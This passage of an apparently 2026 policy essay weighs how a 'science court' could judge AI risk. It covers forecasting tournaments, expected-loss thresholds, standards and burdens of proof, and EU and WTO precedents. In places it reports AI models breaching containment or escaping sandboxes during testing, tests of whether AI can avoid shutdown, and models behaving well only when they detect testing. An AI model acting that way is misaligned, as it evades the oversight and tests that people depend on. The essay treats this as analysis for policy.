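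An opposing advocate might have prevented errors in both directions. One who doubted the glacier claim would have asked for its source, which was a report by an environmental group, not a peer-reviewed study. One who feared fast sea-level rise could have insisted on publishing a figure for the ice sheets, however uncertain. But no court could hear advocates on every claim in a thousand-page report. A consensus assessment can cover the many facts that nobody seriously disputes with less work, and it can help a court find the few claims that deserve a hearing.

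### Two attempts to debate AI risk

The closest evidence on AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies forecasting. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The institute reports that 80 were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two) and 89 were experts on particular risks. They gave probabilities, explained them and tried to persuade each other.

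Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the organisers offered money for good arguments, but few people changed their minds.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. The researchers found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The overestimate suggests a blind spot. The difference between near and distant forecasts is weaker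 evidence of bias, because someone who expects disaster only after AI surpasses humans has no reason to make unusual predictions about the next two years.

The debate was also fairly limited. In comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one self-described participant said only about a third of his group joined the discussion. Another, a biologist, could not persuade the superforecasters about biological risks, partly because the rules forbade sharing dangerous details. A science court would face the same difficulty with cyberattacks, because an advocate who publicly proves that an attack works also teaches people how to carry it out.

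In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, met eleven people concerned about AI. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned group.

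All 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics read arguments for AI risk before the debate and then questioned experts. Over eight weeks, participants argued online and in about 35 moderated one-hour calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

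| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. By the end, the sceptics could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap either.

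### What the disagreement turned on

The two groups made similar predictions about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that level, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how well society would respond, and how hard it would be to kill everyone.

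The last of these explains only part of the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, the median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. Timing explains more. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

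The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned participants thought a species usually does badly when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did when humans reached their continents.

Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if the answer was yes, and the concerned group would worry less if it was no. Yet participants' estimates implied that the answer would narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair, one from each group, by only about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

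Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how a useful question can have little effect. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain reassuring development is 20% likely. If it happened, their estimate would fall to 6.2%. They think it is 80% likely not to happen, in which case their estimate would rise by less than five percentage points, to 29.7%. Weighted by likelihood, the two estimates average the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7).

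The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. The dispute over the break-ins of July 2026 shows how hard it can be to agree afterwards on what counts as such a demonstration. A court could ask both sides in advance which test result would count against their view, and publish their answers.

A court could still work even though these debates changed so few minds. Kantrowitz wanted advocates to inform judges who had not yet taken a side, not to convert each other, and neither project had judges. But judges would bring their own assumptions. If they thought the world usually changes slowly, they would probably end up near the sceptics' estimate however well the other side argued. A finding about the year 2100 would therefore depend heavily on who the judges were, unlike a finding about a sandbox, which could depend mostly on the test.

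### How the near-term forecasts scored

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes are now known. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%.

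These results seem to favour the experts, and they do count against dismissing those experts as alarmists about the pace of AI. But climate experts also expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did, and they were further from the truth. The median climate expert predicted that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may simply expect fast technical progress in their own field, which was right for AI and wrong for carbon removal.

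Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting within their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Individuals in either group did not usually do better than assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, as Condorcet would have expected. It was slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but the data do not show that it was more accurate than assuming trends would continue.

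Forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions had almost no correlation with their views about existential risk. This is the most important result for a court, because its record would have to rest on near-term questions. The result could change when more questions resolve in 2030.

### Could forecasters replace the court?

Forecasting is cheaper and faster than a hearing. The adversarial collaboration's quick forecasts took about ten minutes each, so a group of forecasters could have answered several questions about GPT-6 Astra in the 27 days between OpenAI's warning and the rollout. They could do better on recurring questions, such as whether a new model will escape a certain type of sandbox during testing, because they would learn from their mistakes.

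Questions that resolve late or never are much harder. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, think tournaments fit existential risk badly because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Even a result in 2100 would not settle the disagreement between forecasts of 20% and 0.12%. If no catastrophe had happened, a forecaster who said 20% could reply that the likelier outcome had occurred. That forecast would look clearly wrong only after about fourteen comparable centuries without a catastrophe.

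Prediction markets also can't measure how likely traders think human extinction is. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for instance, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. But nobody could collect on a contract about human extinction, so its price would stay near zero even if every trader expected extinction.

A prediction market would also work poorly for a catastrophe that left survivors. At 4% interest, a dollar in 2100 is worth about five cents in 2026, so even a trader certain of the catastrophe would pay no more than that for a contract that pays a dollar in 2100 if it happens. The organisers could pay interest on the stakes, but few people want to wait 74 years for a profit.

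The tournament's organisers tried to get round the delay by rewarding people who could predict other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe. They may have understood the arguments better, but predicting a group's opinions also means predicting its shared mistakes. The economic advisers of 2007, for example, could have predicted each other's opinions very well, even where those opinions were wrong.

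Another approach is to look for early signs of the distant event. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and turned the interviews into 75 questions whose answers could change people's estimates of AI risk. Such questions would be useful to a court whether or not it also held a forecasting tournament, because they are specific enough for it to hear evidence on.

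Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the form of the question. According to comments beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, members of the public surveyed alongside the tournament gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, than in percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested them. A judge who had to explain a figure under questioning might at least discover that it came from the form of the question.

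Forecasters also cannot obtain a company's private test results. If the public evidence is misleading, even a thousand forecasters will share the mistake, as Dietrich and List's jurors do. A court with access to documents could improve the evidence, and the losing side would learn from its published reasons which claim had failed.

No experiment has compared all these procedures on the same scientific disputes, but a court could run one. It could ask its judges and a separate group of forecasters for anonymous probabilities before and after each hearing, then calculate Brier scores as the answers became known. If the hearings had not improved anyone's scores after fifty questions, the court could leave most cases to the forecasters and keep its advocates for disputes over evidence that only a company holds.

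## How much proof a verdict should need

Even good judges can be unsure after a hearing, so a court needs a standard of proof, a rule about how strong the evidence must be before the court states a finding. Other institutions set theirs by asking which mistake would be worse. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) takes two examples from Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out to be well, to miss as few heart attacks as possible. Criminal courts acquit some guilty people to convict as few innocent ones as possible. Drug regulators also weigh false positives against false negatives.

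### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose a government has to decide whether to delay a new AI system. Let p be the probability that the system causes a catastrophe without a delay, and L the loss from the catastrophe. Let r be the share of the risk that the delay would remove, and C the loss the delay itself would cause.

Without the delay, the expected loss is pL, the probability of the catastrophe times its size. With the delay, the probability falls to p(1 − r), but the government pays C whatever happens. The delay is better when

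p(1 − r)L + C < pL

which simplifies to

p · r · L > C

If C is 1, L is 1,000 and r is 0.2, the delay is worthwhile when p is above 1 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 0.5%. The threshold is this low because delaying a harmless system loses only 1, while failing to delay a dangerous one gives up a one-in-five chance of avoiding a loss of 1,000, which is worth 199 after subtracting the 1 lost to the delay.

The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate ended with median forecasts of 20% and 0.12%, which fall on opposite sides of this threshold. The delay causes a loss of 1. It prevents an expected loss of 40 if 20% is right, but only 0.24 if 0.12% is right. A court that announced a danger only when catastrophe was more likely than not would return a verdict of "unproven" in both cases, so its verdict would not help the government decide whether to delay.

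People apply this rule in ordinary life without calculating. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Waiting removes the whole risk, so it is worthwhile if the passengers value their lives at more than 500 minutes, or about eight hours, and none of them would ask for proof that the car was going to crash.

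For AI, even the benefit of waiting is disputed. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies the future of AI, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would do this by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. Whether the delay would remove a fifth of the risk depends on what safety researchers achieved in the extra years and on whether every country with a capable laboratory took part. If it removed only 1% of the risk, the threshold would rise from 0.5% to 10%, and if it removed none, no forecast could justify the delay.

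C could also be much higher than 1. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will die eventually, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths, so he thinks even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. If C were 50, the threshold would be 25%, and a forecast of 20% would no longer justify the delay.

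Bostrom's calculation counts only people who already exist. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says in an introductory note that it leaves out the aim of minimising existential risk, along with other important factors. Anyone who cares about future generations would choose a much larger L, which would lower the threshold again. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls this kind of argument for rapid development abhorrent in present circumstances.

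A science court could hear evidence about p and r, but governments would have to choose L and C, which depend largely on what people value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that multiplying a probability by a loss does not give humanity's future an agreed value.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Scientists sometimes report probabilities so low that they would pass any threshold. Johnson reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who helped assess CERN's collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Such a figure is valid only if nobody made a mistake in deriving it.

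Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for mistakes. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. A safety report can supply only this part of the formula.

They give the example of a report that puts the risk at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, disaster is unlikely, and they put the chance at one in a thousand again. The total is

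(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³)

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the report's authors could make their calculation ten times more precise and hardly change the answer.

Retraction rates are one way to check whether one in a thousand is a fair guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and his co-authors cite a study of medical journals that found about six retractions per 100,000 papers. The study estimated that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are also never retracted. Ord and his co-authors acknowledge that physicists may well make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, but physicists' mistakes can still be serious. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an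 explosion of four to eight megatons because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. The explosion was fifteen megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Longer arguments give more opportunities for error. An influential analysis of Brookhaven's collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of turning the Earth into strange matter was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the analysis would have about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

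A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, both will be flawed about once in a million cases. The total risk in the example then drops to about two in a billion, provided the chance of disaster when both are flawed is still one in a thousand. A company might argue that a model cannot break into networks, and also that its sandbox would contain it if it could. These arguments would not be independent if both relied on tests in which the model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested.

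Ord and his co-authors argue that the formula does not forbid everything, even though nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They say a dropped pencil has no plausible way of doing so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should be taken at face value, the estimate in their example would be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

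The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. For CERN's collider, Ord and his co-authors imagine a limit of 1,000 expected deaths from an accident that would kill 6.5 billion people. With a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw in the argument, the experiment would be acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 0.15%. They thought this too bold to assume without further argument. A physicist could reply that a mistake in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger, and that the true figure might be millions of times lower. The formula cannot settle that disagreement, but judges can use it to see that they should ask the physicist how likely disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed.

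The formula matters most for AI when a developer makes a reassuring claim. Suppose a company puts the risk from a model at 0.01%, but its argument has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. If the risk would be 20% in that case, the total is about 1%, twice the threshold in the earlier example. The formula changes an alarming estimate much less. A court also should not automatically apply it to the sceptical forecasters' 0.12%, because they may already have allowed for being wrong when they gave an overall opinion.

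### Kent and the 120 deaths

Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, thought that the collider physicists had misjudged their risks even if their calculations were correct. A team led by the CERN theorist Alvaro de Rújula had calculated that the chance of Brookhaven's collider destroying the Earth during its ten-year life was below two in 100 million, and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent multiplied that bound by the world's population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He did not believe anyone would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

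Brookhaven's own panel did worse. Under its most cautious assumptions, it first put the risk at no more than about one in 10,000, which it described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The revised limit was one in 100,000, and a risk that high would mean 60,000 expected deaths.

De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the number of people on Earth. His one good reason for caution about the result was that an upper bound is not an estimate. The evidence was consistent with a risk of zero, and Kent agreed that the true risk was probably zero or close to it. But Kent argued that people who rely on the bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly as high as the bound, and that they need more evidence if they would not.

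Judges could make the same mistake with AI tests. If a model fails to escape from a sandbox in 1,000 independent trials, they can be 95% confident only that it escapes less than about 0.3% of the time under those conditions. A company that runs the model a million times a day would need a much stronger result. The court should therefore publish the highest risk consistent with the evidence, rather than just report that the testers found no danger.

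Kent then asked what annual risk of extinction would be acceptable. Britain's radiation authority wanted the risk from certain rare events at nuclear waste sites to stay below one in a million per year, and those events would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent applied a similar standard to the death of the whole population and got a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If humanity could otherwise last another billion years, extinction would also prevent about 10¹⁷ future lives, and the limit would fall to 10⁻²² per year.

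Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a less strict standard, under which an artificial risk of extinction from the collider might be acceptable if it was smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent put that natural risk at around one in a billion per year. He replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not excuse itself by pointing out how many people die of natural causes.

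Nobody could show that frontier AI meets Kent's strictest limits. His earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, calls even a one-in-a-million chance of error "far from negligible" when the subject is global catastrophe. No argument about AI is nearly that reliable, so a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ would in effect be a ban. Kent also accepted that his stricter limits gave too little weight to benefits, which matter more for a technology that might cure diseases than for a collider. It is easier to follow his advice to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, so that nobody can choose a limit to suit a result they already have.

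### Whether guesses should count

The threshold rule needs a value for p. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound way to justify one for extinction from AI. Car insurers can use records of past accidents involving similar drivers, and astronomers can combine physics with data on thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often a large one will come. Forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable record or theory and must rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

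They also doubt that a forecaster's record would help. They compare a forecaster who always states the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead under a common logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score. A science court that scored its judges on even five thousand questions could not tell whether they had this fault. If the threshold for delay were 0.5%, judges who never went below 1% would always favour delay.

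Narayanan and Kapoor argue on political grounds that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), law professor Matthew Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. He points out that governments already act on pandemics and climate change without exact odds. A government that declares p unknowable and lets development continue is still acting as though p were below the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions are likely to increase existential risk, but as one reader commented on their essay, that is hard to know if nobody can estimate the risk.

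Tokson thinks people can estimate the risk that AI wipes out humanity by breaking it into parts, such as the chance that someone builds AI more capable than humans, the chance that its goals conflict with ours, and the chance that it then wipes us out. Each part has some precedent, including the many species that humans have driven to extinction. Multiplying the parts gives an overall estimate, but it also compounds disagreements. If one person's estimate for each of the three parts is three times another's, their overall estimates will differ by a factor of 27.

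Tokson also recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule does not require probabilities, but if a delay removes only a fifth of the risk, extinction is the worst outcome with or without the delay, so maximin cannot choose between the two. His case for regulation depends on the claim that regulation would make catastrophe less likely, so it still requires p and r.

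Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100. The engineers did not base their estimate on a large set of trials either. Price says risk managers routinely have to work with rough numbers from qualified people, because doing nothing is also a choice.

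The usual objection to Price's rule is "Pascal's mugging", in which someone makes a wild threat so terrible that even a tiny chance of its being true seems to demand obedience. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that this assumes what they dispute, since an estimate of 10% is no better than one in a billion if neither has any basis. Price has a stronger position if he asks only for attention to the risk. Holding a hearing or paying for research costs far less than stopping an industry, so a much smaller chance of catastrophe can justify doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor have less reason to object to that, because better evidence about AI would be useful even if the extinction risk turned out to be negligible.

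In *Science and speculation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) takes the risk very seriously but has more sympathy for the other side than most people who share her concern. She compares science to a court that excludes hearsay. Both reject some good evidence because people are biased, and both need rules that everyone can check. She fears that looser standards would lead to vaccine bans more often than to careful AI regulation. The upheaval in the US vaccine committee in 2025 gives that fear some support.

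Strict standards of proof make verdicts slower. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and Cotra thinks scientists took about eighty years to reach anything like a consensus. AI changes much faster. A randomised trial by METR found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from later that year, the experiment broke down because participants dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on to avoid working without AI.

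Cotra says that science's conservative norms have a serious chance of getting people killed in the case of AI. She still hopes for a consensus strong enough to support technical standards in time, partly because new models provide so much to test. A critic who wants to act sooner could answer that she has no evidence the consensus will come soon enough, and that a delay would have irreversible consequences. Cotra could reply that a government free to act on weak evidence will not always act on the evidence that worries the critic.

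A science court could partly satisfy both of them by keeping its standard for facts separate from the government's standard for action. The police can search a house on less evidence than a jury needs to convict its owner. Similarly, judges could demand strong evidence before calling something an established fact, and publish expert opinion under a separate label. A government could then order a month of extra tests based on expert opinion, but wait for established facts before closing a laboratory.

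### Four ways to state the same finding

The wording of a verdict can affect whether a government learns what it needs to know. The table shows four ways to report the evidence when experts' estimates of p range from 0.12% to 20% and the government's threshold is 0.5%.

| Form of verdict | What the court might publish | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "The danger is unproven." | Nothing about which side of the threshold p is on |
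| Single probability | "The chance is 3%." | A clear case for delay, though the figure is mostly the judges' opinion |
| Range | "Estimates run from 0.12% to 20%." | The evidence does not settle the matter |
| Belief and Plausibility | How strong the evidence is for catastrophe, and how much room the evidence against it leaves | How much of the dispute comes from ignorance |

A range is often the most honest of these, and it can still be enough for a decision. If every credible estimate lay between 0.001% and 0.1%, the government could let the system go ahead without knowing which one was right. A yes-or-no answer is useful if the question includes a number, such as whether p exceeds 0.5%. The government would have to supply that number, because it depends on L and C.

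Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side certainly has a star, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who judged only by the visible sides would instead give a single probability of one in three.

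For AI, he would ask experts how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen and how certain that it won't. The remainder is ignorance, so the three numbers add up to 100%. He calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the certainty that it will happen by the sum of the two certainties. An expert who says 25% might be 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety. Another who says 25% might be 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of safety and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. A government that heard the second answer would probably want to fund more research.

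Lohn applies this to the debate between sceptics and concerned experts, who began with medians of 0.1% and 25%. Both groups could have been 0.05% certain of catastrophe, with the sceptics about 50% certain of safety and the concerned group only 0.15%. Then they would have been arguing about the evidence for safety, and an adversary hearing could have concentrated on it. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked them the extra questions. Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that they also differed over the evidence for catastrophe.

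The method has trouble combining experts' judgments. Lohn considers one expert who is 15% certain of catastrophe and another who is 20% certain, each with independent evidence. If both treat the remainder as ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If both assign the remainder to safety instead, it falls to 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Judges would have to choose a rule before they saw the results, or a losing advocate could fairly accuse them of picking the answer. Lohn admits that his numbers still try to quantify the unknowable, and that experts may be worse at giving them than at giving probabilities, which they have practised more.

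Belief and Plausibility also don't settle the decision. If both groups had a Belief of 0.05%, a government that acted only on Belief would refuse to delay, because that is below the 0.5% threshold. A government that acted on Plausibility would delay whichever group it listened to, because the figure would be about 50% for the sceptics and nearly 100% for the concerned group. When the two numbers lead to different decisions, a government has to choose which to use, which amounts to deciding who has the burden of proof.

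### Who loses if the evidence runs out

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. Suppose the judges cannot narrow the earlier range of 0.12% to 20%. If developers must show that the risk is below 0.5%, they lose and the system waits, but if objectors must show that it is above 0.5%, they lose and the system goes ahead. The evidence could be the same in both cases, and anyone who knew the rule and the range could predict the result before the hearing.

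Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because they are asking the state to limit others' freedom. Price puts it on people who want to set the risk aside, because they would be responsible for the worse mistake. Both principles work well in other settings. Criminal courts protect the accused, as Narayanan and Kapoor would protect developers. But an acquittal rarely endangers everyone else, as a wrong verdict on advanced AI could, and the passengers in Häggström's taxi would not accept having to prove the jump unsafe.

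Developers already carry part of the burden of proof when they write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a common definition of a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries, and Britain's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. But the paper finds that safety cases about AI alignment, which argue that a system's goals are acceptable, differ considerably from established practice and are seldom treated as something to maintain throughout a system's life. That would be a serious gap in a hearing, because a case that was sound at release could fail when customers connected the model to new tools.

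The burden of proof also affects what evidence gets produced. If objectors carry it, a developer can benefit from not running a test that its model might fail, but if developers carry it, objectors can benefit from raising doubts that no test could remove. Developers have the models, the logs and the money for testing, which is a good reason to ask more of them, but not to ask for the impossible, such as proof that a model is harmless in every respect.

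A court could divide the burden of proof. Objectors would first have to describe a specific way the model could cause harm and give some evidence for it, which would exclude objections based only on a remote possibility of enormous harm. The developer would then have to show that the risk from that route was below a limit announced in advance. Both sides could meet their burden if the claim were that a model can break out of a named type of sandbox. But if the claim were that people will lose control of some future system, the developer would have nothing to test. Putting the burden on developers would then amount to a ban until the science improved, while putting it on objectors would amount to permission. Governments should make that choice openly instead of leaving it to a rule of procedure.

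They could also require more proof for bigger steps. If a month's delay for testing cost 0.01 and removed 2% of the risk, with L still at 1,000, the threshold would be 0.05%. Even the sceptics' forecast of 0.12% would then justify the delay. A delay until 2040 costs far more, so its supporters should have to produce correspondingly better evidence that the danger is real and that the extra years would reduce it.

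## What force a verdict has between states

Suppose the judges find that a new model can break out of its developer's sandbox. If their verdict is only advice, governments may ignore it without explanation. A stronger verdict would create a duty to respond, so a government could disagree but would have to publish its reasons by a deadline. If the verdict is binding, a government that ignores it breaks the law.

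Kantrowitz wanted his court to give advice, as the UN's AI panel does. In Britain, the Climate Change Act of 2008 requires ministers to give Parliament a response to an expert committee's yearly report. Several international courts issue binding rulings, but none has a police force, so their effect depends heavily on how the losing state reacts.

### The EU's scientific panel

For AI, the closest thing to a duty to respond is in the European Union. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed sixty independent experts to help enforce the AI Act. According to the Commission, most work in academia, they serve renewable two-year terms, and no country may have more than three. One of them is Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's panel.

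These experts can send a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk to the EU. At least 31 of them, a simple majority, would have to agree under the rule in Springflod's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may" then use its powers to assess the matter. It can demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, order the developer to withdraw it from the European market.

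The word "may" leaves the Commission free to do nothing. It can also investigate without an alert. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 29, less than a month after gaining that power. An alert is therefore closer to advice than to a verdict that requires a response. Still, officials would find it awkward to ignore a reasoned warning from most of their own experts.

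The panel does not seem to have sent an alert yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25, 2026, lists alerts among the panel's tasks but does not mention any that have been sent. So far, the experts have contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model breached containment, and they are still deciding what to study first. They have signed confidentiality declarations, and alerts go through a secure channel, so the public might not hear of an alert immediately.

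The AI Act may also have a gap. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether it covers models that escape during testing. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which civil-society groups and researchers complain that the act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

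A small amendment could require the Commission to publish an answer to the alert within, say, thirty days. Officials could still write an evasive reply, but anyone could compare it with the experts' reasons.

### Hormones in beef

The World Trade Organization (WTO) can issue binding rulings on disputes that involve science. Under its agreement on food safety, a country may ban a product to protect health, but it must base the ban on a risk assessment. The United States and Canada used this rule to challenge the EU's ban on meat from animals given any of six growth hormones.

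Three trade specialists heard the case. They consulted five scientists individually, along with an official from Codex, the international body that sets food standards. George Lucier, an American toxicologist, gave the EU its best scientific support. He estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from hormones used to fatten cattle.

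The WTO's Appellate Body, which later stopped hearing cases because of a dispute over its powers, gave the final verdict in January 1998. The judges accepted that a government may act on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists. But they held that Lucier's estimate could not outweigh the studies that had found no danger, because he had not based it on studies of hormone residues in meat. The EU lost because it had no risk assessment that supported its ban, so the judges did not have to decide whether the beef was completely safe.

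The EU had until May 13, 1999 to change its law and did not, as Quimbee's *European Communities—Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products* notes. That July the United States and Canada, which had won the case, retaliated with higher tariffs on European goods. The European Commission's *WT/DS48* puts the permitted retaliation at US$116.8 million for the United States, and Canada's was about a tenth of that.

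The EU commissioned more research, revised the ban and argued in 2004 that the sanctions should end. A second WTO panel sided with the United States and Canada, but the Appellate Body reversed most of its conclusions in October 2008, according to The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat* (2008). One reason was that two of the panel's scientific advisers had helped prepare the international safety evaluations that the EU was contesting, so the panel had asked them to assess criticism of their own work.

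In 2009 the two sides made a deal under which the EU would import more hormone-free beef and the United States would ease its tariffs. The EU kept the ban, which was still in force nineteen years after the verdict, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017). The ruling had let the winners impose tariffs in response to the ban, and the EU decided that keeping it was worth the cost.

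### Genetically modified crops

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained that the EU had stopped approving genetically modified crops in 1998. *European Communities* (Howse and Horn, 2009) describes the stoppage as a political decision by EU governments to wait until they agreed on stricter rules.

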